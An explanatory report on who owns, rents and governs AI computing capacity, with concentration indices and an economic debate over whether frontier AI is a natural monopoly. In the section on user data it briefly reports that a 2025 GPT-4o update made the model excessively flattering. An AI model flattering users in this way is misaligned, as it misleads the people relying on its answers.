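# Concentrated control of AI compute and energy: causes, dangers and the case for decentralisation

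## Who owns, rents and governs AI computing capacity?

Compute is the computing capacity that companies, governments and researchers use to develop and run artificial intelligence. It comes from AI chips, specialised processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers, until its outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests or do work, and continues for as long as people use the model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes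 training.

Most of this work happens in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of servers and their power and cooling equipment. A data centre's size can be measured in chips, operations per second or watts. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using data centres with a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, enough electricity for about 1.5 million average American homes.

A few companies own most AI computing hardware, and even fewer can make it. Critics fear that whoever controls compute will also control what AI does and who gains from it, and some want to decentralise it by spreading control among many parties. Others reply that large, closely held data centres are cheaper to run and easier to supervise. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing who owns, rents and governs computing capacity today, since each is a different kind of control.

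An owner of chips decides who may rent them. A user decides what the chips work on while the rental contract lasts. A supplier makes the chips, or a part or machine needed to make them, and decides who gets the next batch. A government with jurisdiction over any of these companies can forbid a sale or rental even if it owns no chips. One company often has several of these roles. Google designs its own AI chips, owns more AI compute than any other company, rents much of it out, and uses some for its Gemini models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is mainly a user.

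### Owning chips

The fullest public estimates of ownership come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Buyers seldom publish how many chips they have, so Epoch AI starts from chip makers' sales and uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to divide them among buyers. To add up different kinds of chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100 processor. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

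Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that five hyperscalers, companies with very large fleets of data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of those were chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world total. The remaining owners include "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave (newer firms that mostly rent out AI hardware), businesses that buy their own chips, national laboratories, and projects sponsored by governments outside the United States. Those government-sponsored projects took about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies seem to own most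 of them.

The 71% figure depends on how Epoch AI counts compute and decides who owns it. It applies no strict legal test of ownership, and credits a facility to the technology company even if outside investors own part of it. It counts compute that an AI developer rents as the cloud company's. Epoch AI (2026) also assigned every chip Google designed to Google, but planned to revisit this rule once Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, began selling such chips to outside customers like Anthropic. The figures also include chips that had been sold but not yet installed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), perhaps 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, or 12 million if installation took longer than assumed.

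Peak speed is also an imperfect guide to useful work, because it leaves out memory and the connections between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. A fleet of recent chips can therefore run more AI agents than its size in H100-equivalents suggests.

The ownership data stop at the end of 2025, and computing capacity has grown quickly since. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in computing power in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than the median estimate of all the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025.

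### Using and renting chips

Who uses the chips is a separate question with less certain answers. Epoch AI's estimates of September 2026 cover five frontier developers, organisations that build models at or near the highest current capability. The table shows each developer's total use in December 2025 for research, training and inference. The last two columns are derived from the medians and used in a later calculation.

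| Developer | Median use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Squared share × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

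The intervals overlap so much that OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind may not be real. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI.

The evidence is better for some rows than for others. OpenAI published its year-end capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts those figures into chips by assuming that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips each year that Nvidia was selling. A second estimate, of 1.64 million H100-equivalents, is based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 and is close to the first. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for OpenAI's own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI widened its uncertainty interval to allow for bias and checked the result against the size of an Amazon campus in Indiana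 that serves Anthropic. Google and Meta are even harder to estimate because both companies divide their chips among frontier models, advertising and recommendation systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers, and neither publishes the split.

Almost all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners. OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. The two developers probably rent because building data centres is so expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus, at about 1.1 gigawatts, has cost about $35 billion to build. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion. A hyperscaler can pay for such a site with profits from its other businesses and recover the money through years of rent, while the developer spreads its payments over a long contract. Both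 developers have reportedly shown interest in owning hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google-designed chips in 2026.

Developers that rent computing capacity depend on landlords that are often also competitors. Anthropic rents from Google, whose DeepMind laboratory builds rival models. In 2026 Anthropic also began renting all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of the larger Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had built Colossus 1, with a capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, for its own use before SpaceX acquired the company. Epoch AI now lists different companies as the owner and user of Colossus 1. Landlords also depend on their tenants, since the owner of a $35 billion campus needs customers who can fill it.

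Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using between 10% and 15%. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, to models that anyone can download and run, and to work outside language models, such as recommendation systems. The leaders' share seems to be rising. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two developers with 20% of the total kept growing a third faster than the world's stock, they would reach 40% in about two and a half years and roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI presents this as a naive illustration, and developers cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever.

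Most newer figures for compute use are plans or forecasts. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have five to six gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026.

### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities often summarise market shares in a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index or HHI. It squares each participant's share of the market, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

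HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. If one of the four has 70% and the others have 10% each, the score rises to 5,200, because squaring gives large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Since 2023, United States agencies have treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated, compared with 2,500 under their 2010 guidelines.

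The last column of the table above applies the formula to the five developers. Their squared shares add up to 2,219, which is above the American threshold and equivalent to a market of about four and a half equal firms. This calculation treats the five as the whole market, although they are only part of it. Measured against the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide, OpenAI's share falls from 28% to 11%, the others shrink in proportion, and the five contribute only about 325 points. If just 12 million are operating, they contribute about 580. Other users would add to either figure, but not by much if they are numerous and small.

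The choice of boundary affects the index far more than the error in the estimates does, and can make the same stock of chips look highly concentrated or hardly concentrated at all. Moving Google DeepMind's figure from the bottom of its interval to the top, with the others at their medians, keeps the five-firm index between about 2,200 and 2,450. Counting by owner instead puts the index somewhere between 1,150 and 1,500. Google owns a quarter of the world total, Meta a tenth, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle about 36% between them. The range depends on how those three divide their part, and the calculation again leaves out the squared shares of all other owners.

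The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed the index for successive layers of the industry's supply chain, with values as of July 2026.

| Layer | Basis of the shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Traffic on the OpenRouter platform, 20 July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | Revenue from cloud infrastructure, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
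| High-bandwidth memory | Suppliers' shares, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC's 90% share, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML as sole maker | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Packaging joins the processor and the memory into a working unit. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on the silicon. Concentration therefore rises steeply from the products people use to the equipment needed to make them. Akimitsu argues that public debate and regulators have wrongly focused on the products, and that the upstream layers are chokepoints, meaning inputs with so few suppliers and substitutes that withholding them stops production downstream.

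The ranking is convincing, but the low scores are less certain than the high ones. OpenRouter passes requests to many different models for customers who want to switch between them, so its traffic excludes people using ChatGPT's own app. Chinese models with downloadable weights drew about 66% of activity there in July 2026, a larger share than revenue or user numbers alone would suggest. Akimitsu calls the measure a proxy and a snapshot from a single platform. The cloud figure also relies on a proxy, since it uses revenue from all cloud services to represent installed AI hardware, and it leaves out chips that companies such as Meta keep for their own use. At the high end, ASML's position as the only company in its market is undisputed.

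Akimitsu also answers the boundary problem. A narrow market definition exaggerates concentration when buyers can easily switch to something else. The packaging and lithography layers are single production steps with few or no ready substitutes, so in his view their high scores reflect a real bottleneck. That reasoning holds for the machines but less well for "frontier developers", because a customer with a routine task can often use a cheaper model from outside the five.

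Even when the market's boundary is drawn correctly, a high concentration index does not prove market power, the ability to hold prices above the competitive level or to impose terms. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers from worse ones. A firm with a large share may also be unable to raise its price if rivals can enter easily or its buyers are powerful. TSMC packages about 90% of advanced AI chips, but it sells to a handful of very large customers, and one firm supplies about 86% of the AI chips that reach the market. Without evidence on prices, margins and contracts, the index doesn't show whether TSMC or its customers have more bargaining power. It also doesn't show whether one firm could serve the market more cheaply than several, because that depends on costs rather than present shares.

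A low concentration index can also mislead, because scoring each layer separately hides firms that operate in several. Google has a modest share of model usage and a larger share of the cloud market, but neither figure reflects that it also designs chips, owns data centres and rents computing capacity to rival model developers.

### Countries and jurisdiction

AI compute is far more concentrated by country than by firm. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These estimates, from October 2026, rest mainly on customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, gives the American share as 78% among chips acquired in the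 first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, because so many of its chips are slow. The two countries' compute shares alone give a national HHI of at least 5,280, far above any of the firm-level figures for owners or users.

Compute located in a country is not always owned by that country's companies. American hyperscalers build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent capacity outside China. This is one reason why 10% of compute is located in China but Chinese companies own only 5%. Another is that the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total. *No Red Flags* (2026), by the industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts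 of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the ratio of chips to watts in OpenAI's fleet. This is near the top of Epoch AI's range, although the later date may account for part of the difference. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

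Comparing single sites makes the gap more concrete. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images they had bought of a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. They counted the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much heat those could remove, and inferred that four buildings suited to AI could supply their servers with 286 megawatts. Three of the four showed signs of operating, such as water vapour over a cooling tower or a coloured blur from turning fans. Assuming that Huawei filled the buildings with the chips it had been selling four months earlier, they estimated that there were about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

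Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. Even at the top of the estimated range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Electricity alone does not explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that the operating buildings supply 170 megawatts to their servers. That works out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly half of what Epoch AI assumes for a fleet of Nvidia chips like OpenAI's. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

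Horinger alone doesn't represent China, and two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed it. But the chip shortage affects the whole country. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips each company makes by their speed and find that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia.

Legal jurisdiction explains much of this gap. Since 2022 the United States has barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, even though neither the American government nor, after a sale, the chip designer would own most of them. On paper, the rules still apply after a chip crosses a border, but Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Rentals have been harder to police than sales because a customer in Beijing can use a chip that stays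 in a third country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot enforce its policies without a "know your customer" scheme or something similar. The American government moved against both such rentals and smuggling in November 2026, according to the commentator Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Jurisdiction also limits competition law. Although an American authority can review a merger between cloud companies, it cannot create a competitor to ASML. Akimitsu concludes that governments will instead use trade and industrial policy to contest the most concentrated layers.

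### Three things to decentralise

Decentralising compute can mean spreading its ownership, its physical location or the right to decide how people use it. Existing facilities show that one of these can be spread without the others.

A single data centre can have several owners. Meta will share the ownership and risks of its Hyperion data centre, which was still under construction when Epoch AI described it, with outside investors. Epoch AI still counts such jointly owned compute as the technology company's because it considers that company to be in control of it.

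Data centres in different places can still have the same owner. Project Rainier, Amazon's programme of data centres for Anthropic, includes the Indiana campus, which held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and probably another site in Mississippi with around 200,000. Using sites in two states limits the damage from a local storm or grid failure, but a decision by Amazon would still affect both.

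Decision rights are the least visible of the three. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips and sells access to them to its cloud customers. Epoch AI points out that a developer in OpenAI's position may lack operational control over the hardware, and so be unable to switch it from serving customers to research. OpenAI has also received no share of the revenue from this service since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. Under such an arrangement, the developer designs the model, while the cloud company decides how many chips run it and for whom. A map of the buildings or a register of their owners would show only Microsoft.

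## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more could. Local water supply is a standard example, since a second set of pipes under the same street would cost nearly as much as the first and deliver no more water. If frontier AI is also a natural monopoly, only one of the five leading developers may survive, regardless of who owns the chips, and keeping several in business would waste compute. If it isn't, today's concentration has some other cause and may not last.

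Economists test for natural monopoly with a cost function, C(Q), which gives the lowest total cost at which a firm can produce a quantity Q. For an AI developer, Q might be the number of requests its models answer in a year. William Baumol, in *On the Proper Cost Tests for Natural Monopoly in a Multiproduct Industry* (1977), based the definition on subadditivity, which means that dividing production between two firms always raises the total cost:

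C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Subadditivity concerns only costs. A firm can also come to dominate a market through network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as others join, as on Facebook. Or it can dominate through its conduct, such as buying up rivals or tying suppliers to exclusive contracts. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* treats such conduct as a danger however the market would naturally develop. McNish (2026) proposes an updated concept of natural monopoly that accepts either inexhaustible economies of scale or network effects, so people can disagree about whether AI is a natural monopoly simply because they define the term differently.

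Subadditive costs also do not guarantee that only one firm survives. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* adds that the monopoly must be sustainable, meaning that no entrant could make a profit. A newcomer with a distinctive product might well be profitable, even though its entry raises the industry's total costs.

### The cost of a second developer

In the simplest case a developer pays a fixed cost, F, to create a model, and then a constant cost, c, for each unit of service:

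C(q) = F + cq

A single firm pays F once. Two firms pay it twice, while their serving costs add up to the same total as before. Any fixed cost at all therefore makes this function subadditive, and by that standard films, medicines and most software are natural monopolies too. It is more useful to ask how much the duplication wastes. With n firms instead of one, the industry's costs rise by the fraction

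(n − 1)F / (F + cQ)

where Q is the industry's total output.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to serve ChatGPT's users, against revenue of more than $10 billion. It concludes that fixed costs are too small relative to the market to keep rivals out. The table compares these figures with a case in which the fixed cost equals the serving cost.

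| Fixed cost per firm | Serving cost, whole market | Total with one firm | Total with two firms | Total with five firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $5bn | $6bn | $7bn | $10bn |
| $5bn | $5bn | $10bn | $15bn | $30bn |

Adding a second firm raises total costs by 17% if development costs a fifth as much as serving, and by 50% if the two cost the same. In the second case, total costs with five firms are three times those with one.

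Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was much closer to the even split in 2025. It projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on compute for research and development (R&D). *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference and $15 billion on all R&D, including salaries.

The $1 billion figure is much lower because it covers only a training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that training runs for OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of its R&D compute budget in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never released. A rival that wants to lead has to pay for similar work of its own.

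However, the fixed share of costs is falling. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and, according to Epoch AI, $1.8 billion on inference. An identical second firm splitting the same customers with OpenAI would have raised total spending on the two by 74%, compared with 51% in 2025. If usage keeps growing faster than research budgets, the industry will move towards the split that Goldstein and Salib assume.

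These percentages apply only to OpenAI's customers, and the whole market is larger. If all five frontier developers had split their December 2025 compute evenly, a single firm with OpenAI's research budget could have served everyone with about 36% less compute. That large saving assumes that the other four laboratories' research was pure duplication. Goldstein and Salib argue that nobody can forecast which approach will work, so progress depends on many companies making large bets, most of which fail. On that view, some of the 36% is needed to discover which approach works.

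### Scarce chips and electricity

The worked example assumes that the serving cost, c, stays the same however large a firm grows, but scarce chips and electricity can raise it. Suppose any firm can serve half the market for $2.5 billion, but pays double for the chips and electricity it needs beyond that point. With a fixed cost of $1 billion, a single firm spends $8.5 billion ($1 billion + $2.5 billion + $5 billion) to serve the whole market. Two firms splitting the market equally spend $7 billion in total, so subadditivity fails. If the fixed cost is $5 billion, one firm is still cheaper, at $12.5 billion against $15 billion for two.

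The result is the same if the cost of an extra unit rises smoothly with output. If C(q) = F + cq + (d/2)q², where d sets how quickly that cost rises, two firms that split total output Q equally have a lower combined cost than one firm whenever dQ²/4 is greater than F. A market that keeps growing eventually passes that point. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (2026) simulates a market in which each extra unit costs a firm more than the last, and finds that a firm's output and profit approach a ceiling as the market grows.

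However, this only works if scarcity affects one large firm more than two smaller ones. When TSMC's packaging lines are full, chips become more expensive for everyone, and splitting the demand between two developers does not increase the supply. If the total serving cost doubles from $5 billion to $10 billion in both cases, one firm spends $11 billion and two spend $12 billion between them. The waste falls to 9%, but one firm is still cheaper. Two firms would be cheaper only if a supplier rationed each customer or a utility limited how much power any one company could draw. Developers can often get round such limits by renting capacity from several companies, as Anthropic does from four.

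In a related argument, Goldstein and Salib suggest that once a ping-pong ball factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build another factory more cheaply than the first firm could. They don't explain why the first firm would pay more, and without such a reason the example doesn't count against natural monopoly.

One traditional reason that firms don't grow indefinitely is that large organisations are hard to manage. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) examines what happens to that limit when machines do most of the work. Its model uses a parameter for how well machine-run firms scale. If the parameter is below one, firms with bounded unit costs stay bounded in size, but if it is above one, production concentrates as the market grows. The model doesn't establish whether the parameter would be above or below one for a real AI company.

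### Why the market might concentrate

In an early paper on the question, *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Berkeley law professor Tejas Narechania argued that some machine-learning applications are natural monopolies, particularly where development and computation are expensive and network effects are strong. The average cost of a query keeps falling as a developer spreads its training costs over more queries. Narechania conceded that software was still cheap to develop compared with a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating it wasted less. That point is weaker now that a single campus for one AI developer costs about $35 billion.

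Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, extend the argument to the whole supply chain. They expect only one or a few foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks) to emerge for each class of application. A company that is strong in one layer of the chain, as Google is in several, can use that position to gain an advantage in the next. In their view, freely downloadable models don't remove the problem, because a business running one at scale may still need a dominant cloud provider.

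Korinek and Vipra (2024) give the fullest economic treatment in *Concentrating Intelligence*. Besides economies of scale, they stress economies of scope, which arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code, so a developer that has paid for it once can enter many markets at little extra cost. They also cite an estimate that spending on training compute for leading models has roughly tripled each year. As fixed costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. But better models also enlarge the market, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether fixed costs or the market will grow faster.

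They describe two ways in which a competitive market could become concentrated. One is tipping, as happened with digital platforms. Many firms enter and lose money for years, most give up, and the survivors earn monopoly profits. AI could tip through what they call an intelligence feedback loop. A laboratory with the best internal model can use it to program and do research, so it builds the next model sooner than its rivals and its lead grows.

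The other is vertical integration, where one company controls successive stages of production. A cloud provider that also develops models could deny rivals compute, and an office-software company could favour its own assistant. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that integration can also lower prices, because an integrated firm doesn't add a profit margin at every stage. Their main example was Microsoft, which in 2024 was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models. OpenAI has since added Oracle and CoreWeave, so at least one large customer was able to end its dependence on a single provider.

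Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a report for the research organisation RAND, assess natural monopoly by looking at economies of scale and scope, network effects, sunk costs (money a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market) and how similar the products are. Similarity matters because a single supplier can satisfy everybody only if customers want much the same thing.

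Development costs clearly create economies of scale and scope, and most of them are sunk, since a superseded model has little resale value. The evidence on product similarity is mixed. On a leaderboard based on blind comparisons of two models' answers, OpenAI's best model in September 2024 beat Google's only about 52% of the time. Korinek and Vipra conclude from this that the models were close substitutes. Goldstein and Salib reply that some users prefer Claude's manner or its code while others prefer ChatGPT, and that customers may pay for both. An average near 50% is compatible with either view because it can hide large differences on particular tasks.

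### How far fast followers help

Goldstein and Salib's main objection to the monopoly argument is that an entrant doesn't have to match the leader's spending, because it can wait a few months and build a model that is nearly as good for far less. GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a considerably better model, V3, for just over $5 million.

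Goldstein and Salib give two reasons to expect this to continue. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, which halve the cost of training a model of given quality about every eight months. Performance also follows a power law, so each further improvement requires a much larger increase in compute. If a model's error shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, for instance, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has an error only about 12% higher. They compare frontier AI to a railway whose construction costs halve every eight months, so that the first company to lay track could not charge monopoly prices for long.

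Both trends can hold while the cost of leading still rises. A cost that halves every eight months falls to about 35% of its starting level in a year. If the leaders' spending triples over the same year, copying last year's best model costs about 12% as much as building this year's. Matching older models therefore gets cheaper while competing for the lead gets harder, and the two sides of this debate are partly describing these different markets.

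The $5 million for DeepSeek V3 also leaves out the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but point out that others can now copy the result without repeating the research. Better evidence on the full cost of following the leading developers comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu used the companies' filings to compare their spending on R&D compute with OpenAI's. Over 12-month periods ending in 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. OpenAI spent 23 to 35 times as much in 2024, but both sums are far more than $5 million. Spending on this scale is possible for a well-funded start-up but not for a university laboratory.

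Followers also depend on the leaders. They can read published research, study how a leading model behaves, or train on its answers, which is known as distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If followers skip much of the experimentation, final training runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute than of the leaders'. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, which fits this prediction, but 12.3% at Z.ai, close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If followers rely heavily on distillation, leaders could slow them down by restricting access to their best models.

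So far the lag has been short. Goldstein and Salib estimate it at about six months, and Epoch AI, reviewing the evidence from 2025, expected new frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year. The leaders also overtake one another. According to Sevilla and colleagues, GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed it within three months.

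Those four months did not bring in enough to pay for the model. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion while GPT-5 was its flagship and spent about $4 billion on inference, leaving roughly $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before the launch. Some of that research will also benefit later models, so the comparison exaggerates the shortfall, but the shortfall is still a problem for the fast-follower argument. Goldstein and Salib cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt to argue that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from their inventions. If a lead ends before it repays the cost of gaining it, fewer companies will be able to stay at the frontier and build new models, even though fast following would keep older ones cheap.

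### Prices, losses and exits in 2026

Prices have moved as Goldstein and Salib would expect. They note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for o3, its leading model earlier in 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. Price per token is an incomplete measure, since models that reason at length use more tokens per task. The downward pressure on prices continued into 2026. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes OpenAI cutting the price of its newest model to win business customers.

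Low prices don't prove that competition will last, because prices are also low during a shake-out. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, though the loss per dollar of revenue shrank from $1.50 to $1.09. OpenAI still depends on investors for about half of what it spends.

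Anthropic's position looks stronger than its headline loss suggests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the prospectus for the company's planned share sale shows a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as Anthropic's share price rose, and that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. He also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute. Anthropic is betting that the market will become far larger, and it would struggle to meet these commitments if its growth stalled.

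Entry and exit are a more direct test of natural monopoly than prices. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three highest-ranked models, which Korinek and Vipra took as evidence that anyone with enough money could enter. But in 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google made deals that took over key staff or technology from three smaller firms, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that rising investment requirements were an important reason.

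The five companies at the top of Korinek and Vipra's September 2024 ranking are the same five whose compute Epoch AI tracked two years later, allowing for xAI's absorption into SpaceX. SpaceX may be changing course, as it now rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. The list includes only selected large developers, but it suggests neither a slide towards one firm nor a broad opening of the frontier.

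### User data and lock-in

Network effects could concentrate the market even if costs did not. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the first product to attract users also collects the newest and most relevant data, which improves the product and attracts more users, so a rival without those users could never catch up.

Goldstein and Salib think this describes an older way of building AI. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more human-written text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems, such as mathematics questions with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers need well-designed problems and simulated environments for this, and having more users does little to supply them. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI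 found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again if models had to learn physical trades by guiding people through the work.

Korinek and Vipra agree that network effects are much weaker for frontier AI than for digital platforms, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans's finding that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the benefit of each extra piece of data shrinks quickly enough.

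Lock-in is a more plausible concern. Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, distinguishes learning across users from learning within a single user's history. An assistant that remembers a customer's projects and preferences becomes harder for that customer to leave, even if its developer learns nothing that helps other users. This helps providers keep existing customers, but unlike a network effect, it gives new customers no reason to choose the largest provider.

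Market shares since 2023 suggest that neither force has been strong enough to protect an early lead. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative AI. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had taken the lead among corporate customers with its coding tools. OpenAI then doubled its business sales in one quarter. Companies evidently still switch between developers, or pay more than one.

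### When rivals set the cost of competing

Frontier developers choose how much to spend, partly in response to one another, whereas the examples so far treat the fixed cost as given by technology. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton called such outlays endogenous sunk costs, because they arise from competition. His theory explains how a market can remain concentrated however large it grows.

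Take a market in which customers spend a total of S and look for the most quality per dollar. Suppose N identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce. In the standard model each earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost. If that cost is a constant F, firms enter until S/N² = F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

A market 100 times larger then supports ten times as many firms, and growth gradually breaks up concentration.

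Now let each firm choose its quality, u, at a fixed cost proportional to u^β. The exponent β sets how steeply costs rise with quality. A larger market makes any improvement more valuable, because the firm can sell it to more customers, so every firm spends more. Firms keep improving quality until a further gain no longer pays, and they keep entering until profits reach zero. Combining the two conditions gives

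N + 1/N = 2 + β/2

Market size, S, no longer appears in the equation. If S grows tenfold, each firm spends ten times as much on quality, so the market still has no room for another firm.

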